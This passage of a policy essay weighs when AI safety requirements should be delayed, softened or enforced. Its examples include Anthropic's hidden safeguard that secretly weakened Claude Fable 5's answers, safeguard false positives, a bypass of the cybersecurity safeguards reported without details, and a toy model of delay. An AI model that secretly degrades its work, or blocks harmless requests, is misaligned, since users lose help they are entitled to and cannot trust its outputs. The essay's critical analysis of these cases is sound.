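*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out a gap in the argument for secrecy. If hidden safeguards are harder to evade, Anthropic should have wanted them for cybersecurity too, where misuse seems more dangerous, but it made those visible. Anthropic had also announced the hidden safeguard in a public document, so a well-funded rival knew to check Fable 5's answers against those of other models. Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this would help a rival detect the safeguard. One thought a Chinese team would work out the pattern within hours, and another replied that people who had never seen the model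 at full strength might not recognise a weakened answer. A student working alone would have more trouble detecting the safeguard than a well-funded rival.

### Objections to the secrecy and to the restriction

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from both open-source researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. If he is right, the secrecy made other safety requirements harder to defend, including those unrelated to Anthropic.

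The best practical objection to the secrecy is that it hides mistakes. Users had often reported harmless requests that Anthropic's older classifiers blocked, which helped the company improve those classifiers, but users can't report errors they can't see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic could have widened a hidden safeguard without outsiders noticing. Safety researchers were affected too, since much of their work resembles ordinary model development. The essay reports that several hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard.

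Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect, who felt Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai said that if Anthropic wanted to slow progress at the frontier, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Under Anthropic's policy, the leading company keeps advancing while its rivals fall further behind. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, thought the restriction would slow medical research that depends on AI.

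Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, and asked why it had not built a visible one for AI research. After Anthropic added one, he wrote that it addressed a key concern but did not fully restore trust. Willison also welcomed the change, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restrictions on AI research entirely. Notifying users could address most of Lambert's complaint but very little of Willison's or Howard's.

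The complaint about secrecy was justified however few people the safeguard affected, because customers need to know when a company deliberately makes its tool give them poor work. The case against the restriction itself is harder to judge, because Lambert and Brown both stood to lose from it and Anthropic stood to lose from removing it. Anthropic justified the restriction on the grounds that other developers might have weaker safeguards, but it restricted all of them, however careful they were. The revised system card even labels the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a heading.

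*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the safeguards were also meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. That danger is more specific, but it would justify a narrower rule than one covering a university in Boston.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, defends the restriction. He thinks Anthropic may legitimately stop customers from using its product to build competing models, whether its motive is safety, business or both. But he sees a tension in the safety case, because Anthropic had also concluded that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. A smaller speed-up could still be dangerous if the people using the model were careless, although Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

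### What changed and what stayed

Anthropic announced the change late on Wednesday, June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card the next day.

| | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted requests | Developing frontier language models | The same |
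| What happens in Anthropic's apps | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer | Opus 4.8 answers |
| What happens in software built on Claude | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer | Fable 5 refuses by default, though developers can arrange for Opus to answer |
| What the user or developer learns | Nothing | That the safeguard was triggered, every time |
| Anthropic's estimate of its reach | About 0.03% of traffic | No figure, but the "vast majority" of AI research should be unaffected |

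The doctoral student might now lose Fable 5's help more often, because Anthropic warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But she would know she was getting Opus 4.8's answer, and could reword her request, use another company's model or report the mistake. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* said Fable 5 had already switched him to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a published paper. He said the answer was good enough that he wouldn't have noticed the switch if he hadn't been told.

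Mowshowitz argues that a visible safeguard would disrupt less work even if it caught ten times as many requests. By Anthropic's original estimate, the hidden version would weaken 0.03% of answers, or 300 in every million. A visible version ten times as broad would redirect 3,000. But if users worried about hidden interference in 3% of their requests, they could not fully trust 30,000 answers in every million. Both the 3% and the tenfold increase are illustrations, but the hesitation among safety researchers suggests that the worry spread well beyond the 0.03%.

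Anthropic fixed the part of the restriction that deserved the complaint, its secrecy, but the new version affects more users who mean no harm. Anthropic did not postpone the restriction or openly reduce what it covered. It is uncertain whether the new version protects as well, because notices make probing easier and the broader classifier may not offset that. Anthropic has not published a test comparing the two versions.

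### The government takes the opposite side

The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of public use came on June 12, two days after Anthropic gave way to its users. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, and took effect immediately. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, this was the first time government action had led a developer to suspend general access to a model.

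Anthropic argued that the report revealed no dangerous ability that weaker models lacked. It based this claim on its own tests, and it had a strong interest in getting Fable 5 back on sale. But it also said that testers at the Commerce Department had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, suspending every user's access for nearly three weeks looks excessive, although the government could not have known that on the first day.

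The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users soon complained about restrictions on coding tasks and blocks on basic biology questions.

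Anthropic had expected complaints like these. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a person who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic had therefore chosen to accept many of the false positives. After June 12 it had a further reason to accept them, because the government could take the model away from every customer at once, which would be a bigger loss than frustrated programmers cancelling their subscriptions.

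### Later figures on false positives

Biology users gained most from the later changes. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on August 7 cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help users understand symptoms or interpret laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

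The 85% figure counts all switches, including correct ones, so it doesn't measure what share of harmless questions the classifier still blocks. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests and research that could be used for either medicine or weapons. If that is accurate, the company removed many false positives and lost little of the protection it wanted.

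Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of that improvement came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do, though it still may not write code to exploit them. The change softens the safeguards, even if it is sensible, and Anthropic has not said how much of the 60% came from better detection.

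Anthropic could also have avoided the trade-off between secrecy and false positives by holding Fable 5 back until its visible classifiers were more accurate. It said that doing this for biology would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Instead, it released Fable 5 early with broad safeguards, which gave most users the model sooner but made biologists wait. That was reasonable for a visible safeguard, because biologists knew about the restriction and could still use Opus. Speed was a much worse reason for hiding the AI-development safeguard, because the people affected could not know they needed an alternative.

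The biology update is the best evidence from Fable 5 that a developer can meet a justified complaint without giving up much protection, though that evidence comes from the company's own tests. The 85% and 60% figures do not cover the AI-development classifier that started the protest, so outsiders cannot tell from them how often it still stops someone like the doctoral student, or how often it misses the rivals it was built to stop.

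## Weighing the harm of delay against the risk of losing the rule

Anthropic corrected its hidden safeguard within two days, but a legislature that postpones a requirement may wait years to learn whether the delay was right. Before deciding, it can at least compare how much harm the requirement would probably prevent if it started now or later. The model below illustrates that comparison with invented numbers and does not estimate the effects of any real rule.

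### A simple model

Suppose an AI safety rule would prevent harm h each month if everyone complied, and the authority looks T months ahead. If it enforces the rule now, the rule survives the backlash with probability p. A surviving rule prevents a share c of the harm, because not everyone complies, and a rule that does not survive prevents none. If the authority waits D months, the rule takes effect with probability q and then prevents a share k of the harm.

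On average, enforcing now prevents p·c·T·h and delaying prevents q·k·(T−D)·h. Delay is therefore better if q·k·(T−D) is greater than p·c·T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Months the authority looks ahead | 120 |
| D | Months of delay | 16 |
| p | Chance that the rule survives if enforced now | 0.6 |
| c | Compliance if enforced now | 0.7 |
| q | Chance that the rule takes effect after the delay | 0.8 |
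| k | Compliance after the delay | 0.9 |

With these numbers, enforcing now prevents 0.6 × 0.7 × 120, or 50.4 months' worth of harm, while delaying prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 104, or about 74.9. Delaying gives up sixteen months of protection but still prevents more harm, because the rule is more likely to last and more companies obey it.

The answer changes if q falls below about 0.54. For Colorado's postponement, q was low from the start because the officials in charge of the law wanted a different law.

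If the backlash does not threaten the rule, delay is justified only if it improves compliance enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. The European Commission, for example, never claimed that starting its high-risk rules on time would lead to their repeal. If the rule is certain to survive with or without a delay (p and q are both 1), a sixteen-month delay is worthwhile only if it raises compliance by more than about 15%, for example from 70% to 81%. If the delay creates a one-in-ten chance of losing the rule, compliance would have to rise from 70% to about 90%.

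Repeated postponements quickly erase the advantage of delaying. If each sixteen-month postponement carries its own one-in-five risk of losing the rule, then after two postponements the rule prevents an average of 50.7 months' worth of harm, almost the same as if it were enforced at once. After three, the average falls to 33.2 months.

### Interim protection and the timing of harm

An interim measure that prevents a quarter of the harm during the delay adds four months' worth of protection, which raises the total for delaying from 74.9 to 78.9. Delay then remains the better choice until q falls below about 0.50. But the public has to tolerate the interim measure, and it did not tolerate the seat-belt interlock.

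In the model, severity alone does not determine whether to delay a rule, though people often argue that a danger is too severe to allow any delay. More severe harm makes it worse to wait but also worse to lose the rule, so h appears on both sides and cancels out. If the monthly risk is constant, the model gives the same answer for a rule that prevents a hundred deaths a month as for one that prevents a single death.

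Enforcing now can be the better choice when harm is concentrated in the sixteen months of the delay. Suppose the models that several developers plan to release in those months could help people make biological weapons, and better defences against such weapons will be ready soon afterwards. Enforcing now would prevent an average of 42% of this extra harm (0.6 × 0.7), and delaying would prevent none. Delay starts with an advantage of 24.5h, so enforcing now is better if the extra harm exceeds about 58h. The average month of the delay would then be more than four and a half times as harmful as a normal one.

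The threshold is lower if opponents need time to get rid of the rule. Congress took fourteen months to ban the interlock mandate, and in the meantime the mandate led some drivers to wear belts. If a new rule is certain to stay in force for its first sixteen months, about 29h of extra harm is enough to favour enforcing now. An interim protection raises the threshold. If it prevents a quarter of both the extra harm and the ordinary harm, the original threshold of 58h rises to about 168h.

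Some harm begins during a delay and continues long after it, such as harm from published model weights or from hiring software that stays exempt from the EU's rules. When weighing a delay, an authority should count all of this harm, including what people suffer years later.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts only the harm that a rule prevents, not what companies spend to comply, which can be much more if they have to hurry. It also leaves out effects on other rules. Enforcing one rule too early can endanger another, as when the interlock's failure led Congress to give itself a veto over air-bag rules. Delaying a rule can encourage companies to ask for more time on every other rule they dislike.

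The biggest weakness is that p and q are guesses, and moderate errors in both can reverse the answer. If p is really 0.75 and q is 0.65, enforcing now prevents 63.0 months' worth of harm and delaying prevents 60.8. William Coleman would have put p very low for air bags in December 1976, but ten months later Congress declined to overturn his successor's mandate. An authority that wants to avoid a fight can also choose numbers that favour waiting. Publishing the numbers would at least let opponents of the delay challenge the guess behind it.

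### A court compares two mistakes

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared the harm of wrongly refusing a one-year delay in car emission limits with the harm of wrongly granting one. In 1970 Congress had ordered manufacturers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from 1975 models by at least 90%. Congress knew that existing technology might not be good enough, so it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits once, for a year.

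Five manufacturers applied for the suspension, and in May 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, turned them down. No car had yet met the limits over the required 50,000 miles, but the EPA had adjusted the manufacturers' test results to predict that the companies could comply in time.

George Allen, an EPA official, argued that the agency could correct wrongly refusing a delay more easily than wrongly granting one. If it refused and nobody could meet the limits, it could relax them later. If it granted a delay and the technology turned out to be ready, manufacturers would already have relied on the extra year.

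The judges thought relaxing the limits late would do serious damage. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors and might build its factories around the strict limits, only for the government to loosen them for slower companies. Because cleaner cars drove worse, Ford would then be selling less attractive cars than its rivals. The judges also didn't believe the government would ever shut down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs.

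The judges expected that delaying the strict emission limits by one year would do little environmental harm. Cars from the 1974 model year already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the technology, estimated that a year's suspension would have only a small effect on total emissions. The judges also raised the possibility that the strict limits might increase pollution if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones.

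The court concluded that wrongly refusing the delay was the riskier mistake, so the EPA needed reliable evidence for its prediction. That prediction rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. The judges gave the EPA sixty days to decide again rather than ordering a delay themselves. They added that their decision did not support any further delay, because a limited "safety valve" was meant to make the 1976 deadline firmer.

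Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the outcome but said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge the EPA's statistics. He would have required the agency to let opponents question its methods before it decided. His approach also suits guesses about p and q, since a judge can't predict how Congress will vote any better than an engineer can.

### Interim limits and a six-year wait

Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay on April 11, 1973, and set interim limits. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), a hearing record that reprints his ruling, gives the figures.

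| Cars | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 limits | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim limits, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limits, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Postponed 1975 limits | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The interim limits achieved just over half of the remaining reduction in most of the country and roughly four-fifths of it in California, so they kept much of the protection that would otherwise have been lost to the delay.

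Ruckelshaus now estimated that General Motors could meet the full limits on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55% and Chrysler on none. He put the industry total at 66%, which he thought too low to satisfy demand for new cars. The court had worried about penalising Ford for its lead, but by April General Motors was well ahead, which shows that evidence about which companies are ready can go out of date within months.

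Ruckelshaus's main reason for the delay was the risk of fitting more than ten million catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, in their first year of mass production. A shortage or defect could have stopped assembly lines across the country. He said he might have discounted this warning if only carmakers had given it, but two companies that made converter parts gave it too, even though a delay would cost them sales. Evidence from people who stand to lose by giving it is a good check on an industry's claim that it needs more time.

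California's stricter limits forced each manufacturer to fit converters to part of its range and learn how to produce them. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so any faults would affect far fewer drivers than in a nationwide start. White (1973) reports in *The auto pollution muddle* that all parties condemned Ruckelshaus's compromise at the time.

The court had treated the delay as lasting a year, but Congress kept extending it. President Ford asked Congress in June 1975 to keep the existing limits until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). The EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) lists two postponements by Congress, in 1974 and 1977, both at the industry's request. The 1977 postponement moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981.

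Both limits took effect unchanged, five and six years late. Congress also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides, from 0.4 grams per mile due in 1976 to 1 gram per mile due in 1981. Cars did not have to meet the 0.4-gram limit until regulators began phasing it in with 1994 models.

If the delay in the model lasts six years instead of sixteen months, delaying prevents only 34.6 months' worth of harm, compared with 50.4 from enforcing now. Interim protection that prevents half the harm during that time, close to what the national interim limits achieved for new cars, raises the total to 70.6. The result depends more on interim protection as the delay gets longer. An authority should therefore base this comparison on the delay it expects, which may be much longer than the one it announces.

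### Companies that expect a delay

So far the model has assumed that compliance doesn't depend on what companies expect the authority to do. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explain why that assumption can fail. They argue that a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still get a worse result than a fixed rule would have given, because people act in advance on what they expect the government to do. Their work on this problem, which economists call time consistency, contributed to their Nobel Prize (2004).

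Their simplest example is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people knew the government would never build flood defences there, they would stay away. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams and levees it never wanted.

In their two-period version, people make an early decision x₁ and a later decision x₂, and the government chooses a policy π₂ in the second period. S is the welfare of society. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so a government choosing the best policy at that point ignores this effect:

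(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor measures how much people change their early decisions because they foresee the later policy. The second measures how much those early decisions matter to society, both directly and through later decisions. Choosing the policy that is best at the time gives the best overall result only if one of these factors is zero. Neither is likely to be zero for a safety rule, because companies prepare for the policy they expect, and their preparation affects how well the rule works. The argument holds even if companies have only a rough idea of what the government will do.

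Suppose the maker of hiring software can spend €100,000 now to prepare for a rule, or risk losing €300,000 if the rule starts while it is unprepared. If a postponement would make early preparation a waste of money, the company should prepare only if it thinks the chance of an on-time start is above one in three. If most companies think the chance is lower, few prepare. When the deadline comes, the authority finds that the industry is unready, and delay may by then be the sensible choice, partly because companies expected it.

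Companies may respond to one delay by expecting another, which lowers k in the model. If only about 61% of them comply when the delayed rule starts, delaying prevents no more harm than enforcing now, even with q still at 0.8.

There is some weak evidence of this effect in the car industry. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* quotes a book that summarises research by Gerard and Lave, who suggest that Chrysler may have neglected emission research because it did not expect regulators to enforce the law, while General Motors and Ford invested heavily. Ruckelshaus's estimate that Chrysler could not meet the limits on any of its sales fits that account, but Chrysler's engineers could also have tried and failed.

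A looser deadline is sometimes more credible than the strictest one. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a law-review commentary, argues that when regulators demand too much, companies can count on someone to relieve them. Companies have little reason to prepare for a rule that the government would never dare to enforce.

### Fixing the conditions in advance

A government can reduce the problem without ruling out delay by deciding beforehand when it will allow it. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a policy rule can set out different responses to different events, as long as the government chooses them in advance.

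The 1970 emissions law let the EPA grant a delay only if it was essential to the public interest, manufacturers had made every good-faith effort to comply, the applicant had established that the technology was unavailable, and the National Academy's study did not contradict that finding. The delay could last only one year, and the EPA had to set interim limits for that year.

The good-faith condition was especially useful because a company can make technology unavailable by not working on it. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to hold back emission controls, a case that ended in a settlement. Under the 1970 law, even a company that expected a delay had to try to comply in order to qualify for one. But the condition is hard to apply because the company knows far more than the regulator about how much effort its engineers have made.

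These conditions restricted the EPA but not Congress, which wrote the later postponements. Manufacturers that failed to convince the agency could still lobby legislators, who did not have to find that anyone had acted in good faith.

Kydland and Prescott suggest making policy rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For example, changes to tax and monetary rules could take effect only two years after Congress passes them. If a legislature applied the same waiting period to changes in AI safety deadlines, companies could not win a postponement in the final months, when an unready industry has its strongest argument. They would have to ask at least two years ahead, while there was still time to prepare. A later legislature could repeal the waiting period, but it would have to do so openly before granting a postponement.

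## What the cases share, where they differ, and the criteria they support

The six cases differ in who objected and in what they objected to, which helps explain why some protections survived and others did not.

| Case | Who objected | Objection to | What changed | What would end the delay | Protection in the meantime | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety: seat-belt interlocks | Drivers, then Congress | Means | Congress banned the mandate | Nothing | A light and chime lasting a few seconds | The mandate never returned |
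| Car safety: air bags and automatic belts | Carmakers, and officials who expected drivers to object | Means and timing | Officials deferred the rule repeatedly and rescinded it once | Usually a date, which officials kept moving | Ordinary seat belts | Automatic protection in every new car by the 1990 model year |
| EU high-risk rules | Companies | Timing, and partly means | Legislators deferred the start by 12 to 16 months and softened some duties | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Earlier bans, new bans and some notices | Rules not yet in force, most standards unfinished |
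| Colorado's AI Act | Technology companies, the governor and the act's own sponsor | Means | Legislators deferred the act by five months, then replaced it | A fixed date, June 30, 2026 | Older anti-discrimination law | No separate duty to prevent discrimination |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Anthropic itself, citing competitors | Means (pausing alone) | Anthropic dropped its general promise and kept narrower ones | Strong safeguards at every highly capable competitor | Existing safeguards and new public reports | No general promise to pause |
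| OpenAI's limits on emotional and sexual conversations | Users, with families and advisers on the other side | Aim, means and secrecy | OpenAI kept GPT-4o for six more months and postponed a promised loosening | OpenAI's own decision | Rerouting of sensitive messages, and the existing ban on erotica | GPT-4o gone from ChatGPT, erotica still banned |
| Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 | Researchers | Secrecy, and for some the aim | Anthropic made the safeguard visible | No delay | The same restriction, with notices | Restriction still in place |

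Few objectors rejected a requirement's purpose. Drivers wanted to survive crashes but hated cars that would not start, and Colorado's technology companies complained about costs and liability without defending discrimination. The clearest exceptions are adults who thought OpenAI had no right to forbid erotica, and researchers who thought Anthropic had no right to restrict AI research. An authority can often change how a requirement works to address complaints, but this will not satisfy people who reject its purpose.

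The interlock is also the only case in which large numbers of ordinary people made a requirement fail. In the other cases, the pressure came mostly from companies, small groups of committed users, or the authority's forecast of what others would do.

### Is the backlash real, and would it defeat the requirement?

An authority should measure rejection before using it as a reason to delay or soften a requirement. William Coleman's forecast that Congress would overturn an air-bag rule looked wrong within ten months. Politicians are generally bad at judging public opinion. Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues asked 866 politicians in four countries how many people supported various policies, and compared more than 10,000 of their estimates with actual opinion. The politicians regularly got the majority view wrong, even among their own party's voters, and were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens.

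The interlock is a hard case for this criterion because regulators had some measurements and still did not foresee the backlash. Drivers of rental cars could not tell researchers how they would feel after months with the device, and some rejection appears only once a rule is in force.

Surveys can also overstate how much people will mind a rule. In *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) studied reactance, the resistance people feel when something restricts their freedom. They analysed existing surveys of almost 50,000 people and ran six experiments with another 4,629. Granulo's university, TUM, reports in *Why people reject new rules* (2025) that the surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, American seat-belt laws and stricter Dutch speed limits. In the experiments, half the participants read that a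 measure such as a vaccine mandate or a meat tax was about to start, and the other half read that it had been in force for a year.

People resisted planned rules more than established ones. Before a rule took effect, they thought more about what they would personally lose, and afterwards they thought more about what society had gained. They objected less when researchers stressed the benefits to society before the rule took effect.

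This is a reason to wait out the initial anger, but it isn't conclusive. Participants who read that a rule was a year old had not lived under it for that year. The surveys may also overstate how reliably anger fades, because smoking bans and seat-belt laws survived their early years, whereas Congress banned the interlock mandate after fourteen months. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* notes that the researchers did not account for trust in government, which is low in the United States on AI. The study also concerns individuals, and a company that keeps losing money under a rule has less reason to get used to it.

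Another drawback of delay is that a rule gains defenders later. In a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that laws are usually most vulnerable early in their first decade, because they need time to build a constituency. Colorado legislators removed the rights in the state's 2024 act before any job applicant had used them, so they faced no opposition from people who had benefited.

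Even measured rejection justifies delay only if enforcing on time would probably be self-defeating. In *If People Would Be Outraged by their Rulings, Should Judges Care*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) accepts that judges may hesitate if a ruling would undermine the cause it is meant to promote. But he thinks such cases are rare, and he sees an argument for forbidding judges to consider outrage at all, because they may predict its effects badly and become too timid. He suggests that presidents, governors and mayors can draw lessons too.

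The interlock met this criterion, but the EU's high-risk rules did not, because the Commission never predicted repeal or mass evasion. Many in the technology industry warned that Colorado's 2024 act would make companies avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The act never applied, so nobody learned how many companies would have given up their Colorado customers.

Anthropic's pause commitment is harder to judge, because a developer can learn whether a long pause would let careless rivals take the lead only by pausing for a long time. The developer can still keep its requirement until a rival actually does what it fears, as OpenAI's adjustment clause provides.

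### What waiting costs and what it achieves

Waiting is easier to justify when the harm in the meantime is limited or reversible. The air-bag deferrals fail this test badly because deaths are irreversible. The EU's delay is a less clear case. A job applicant can sue over discrimination, but only if she learns that software ranked her unfairly. The exemption for older systems could also leave the same software outside the rules for years after the delay ends. An authority should therefore count harm as reversible only if the victims are likely to discover it.

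Interim protection reduces the harm of waiting. OpenAI kept its ban on erotica while it worked on age checks, so the delay did not harm minors. But an interim measure can itself cause a backlash, as the interlock did, so it has to be easier to tolerate than the full requirement. It also has to do some good, unlike the brief light and chime that replaced the interlock.

By the end of a delay, companies should also be better able to comply, or authorities better able to enforce. Requiring only that the delay change something would be too broad. GPT-4o's six-month reprieve made a difference for both its users and OpenAI, but Colorado's five-month delay would also meet that test because it led to a change in the law.

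### Can outsiders hold the authority to its word?

A delay should end at a set date or trigger, without a new decision. The EU's fine-free year for developers of general-purpose models ended on schedule, while OpenAI's "adult mode" has no date and is still on hold. But a date doesn't guarantee that a rule will start, and some rules start without one. Colorado's legislators replaced the state's act even though it had a fixed date, and President Trump signed his order on early access to AI models twelve days after postponing it indefinitely. Still, once a date is set, a rule's opponents must win a new decision to stop it, whereas otherwise its supporters must win one to start it.

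The authority should publish its reasons. Coleman published his forecast about air bags, which allowed his successor to explain why he disagreed and a court to check the explanation. Keeping the workings of a safeguard secret can be justified, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5, but the reason for postponing it rarely needs to be secret. A government can classify the questions in a weapons test and still announce that it has delayed the test because it lacks staff.

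The authority that decides on a delay should also not be simply profiting from it. Anthropic itself decided to drop a promise that might have cost it a great deal, so its reasons deserve more scrutiny. Applied strictly, this criterion would stop developers from ever deferring a costly safeguard, even when users need the time. It would also stop legislators from postponing a rule, since postponement spares them a fight. A more workable test is whether anyone who loses from the delay also thinks it necessary, as the makers of catalytic-converter parts did in 1973.

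An authority should not simply count how many of these criteria it meets. If waiting will change nothing, delay is pointless, even if the authority publishes its reasons and sets a firm date. A missing date or an unexplained decision is easier to fix, and the authority should fix it before postponing anything.

### When to repair, postpone or enforce

If people object to how a safety requirement is carried out, the authority can often change the method without delaying the requirement, as Anthropic did when it added notices to Fable 5.

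Some complaints about means are really about respect. Patashnik (2019) points out in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that people mobilise against policies that seem to slight their values or status, as well as those that cost them money. Will Brown's complaint that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research was about respect, and a notice on each blocked request does not address it. Anthropic could address it better by publishing the conditions under which a careful outside laboratory would get full access.

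Patashnik also suggests making a redistributive programme more ambitious only after it has become established. A safety rule could likewise cover only the few most capable models at first and add others later. Drafters would need to write the later stages into the original law, because otherwise each extension would require a new vote.

Postponing a requirement without changing it makes sense when compliance depends on something that someone is still building. In the EU, this applied much more to biometric systems, which need outside approval, than to hiring software.

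An authority should enforce a rule despite protest when the protesters are the people it restrains, the harm falls on others, and the protest is unlikely to undo the rule. If a developer's agents are breaking into other people's computers, the developer should stop them even if its customers are furious about the interruption. Fear of anger is a particularly weak reason to wait if the anger tends to fade once a rule is in place, as Granulo and his colleagues found.

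### The democratic argument for giving way

A democrat might object that officials have no business weighing up whether to override people who reject a rule. The argument runs as follows:

1. People bound by a rule are entitled to reject it.
2. Officials should respect that rejection, even if they think it mistaken.
3. So when people reject a safety requirement, officials should postpone or soften it.

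The argument has force because an official can know how dangerous something is without knowing how much freedom people should give up to avoid it. Public anger may also be evidence about the rule itself. Sunstein notes that a decision may be wrong if most people disagree with it, but that their disagreement is much weaker evidence if they share a systematic bias or are following one another's opinions.

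However, the people bound by a rule are often not the people it protects. A law requiring AI models to be tested binds a few developers, but patients have at least as much at stake if criminals use an untested model to attack their hospital. If everyone affected by a rule should have a say, the patients' interest in keeping it counts too. This reply is weaker where the risk falls mainly on the person who chooses it. An adult who wants erotic conversations with ChatGPT mainly risks becoming dependent on it herself, so her objection to a restriction deserves more weight than a developer's objection to testing, provided that minors are effectively kept out.

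Officials also have to consider who is rejecting a requirement. Citizens have one vote each, but users' influence depends on how much they pay and how loudly they complain, and many of them live in other countries. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in response to its subscribers, and nobody had asked the public. Users are the best source of information about false positives, but their cancelled subscriptions don't show whether the public thinks a safeguard should exist.

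The loudest rejection often comes from organised industry. Patashnik argues that backlash particularly threatens policies that serve scattered or poorly organised groups, such as consumers, because those groups may lack the incentive or capacity to defend the policies while opponents build powerful coalitions. The future victims of an AI-assisted attack are even harder to organise than consumers because they don't know they will be victims. Officials should not take their silence as consent to a delay. A company's complaint may still be correct, as the one about missing EU standards was, and deserves an answer on its merits.

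Even when a real majority rejects a rule, that alone does not entitle any official to postpone it. Voters also elected the legislature that passed the rule, and a regulator who quietly stops enforcing it overrides the legislature's decision. An open legislative vote to amend or repeal the rule would respect the majority better. The democratic argument therefore supports legislatures that openly delay or soften a rule much more than it supports regulators or companies that do so on their own.

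American legislators have recent reason to check what voters want before delaying or softening AI safety requirements on their behalf. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, but the result does not show which rules those voters favour.

### Do officials overrate their own judgement?

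Defenders of the democratic argument can reply that officials are now deciding whose protest counts, and that officials trust themselves too much. *The expertise paradox* provides evidence of this overconfidence from two experiments with Swedish politicians. They were more likely to dismiss voters' appeals on subjects the politicians knew well, and less willing to accept that the opposing view might be the majority's. The second experiment led politicians to feel more expert, and its results supported the explanation that expertise makes them more confident in their own positions. A regulator who has spent years on AI safety could easily make the same mistake.

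Officials can be just as overconfident about facts. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 national security officials from over forty countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. If they had been less certain on every question, 96% of them would have scored better. These were quick survey answers about world affairs, so they show officials' intuitions more than their considered decisions. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the analysts underconfident, which suggests that careful written forecasts may avoid overconfidence.

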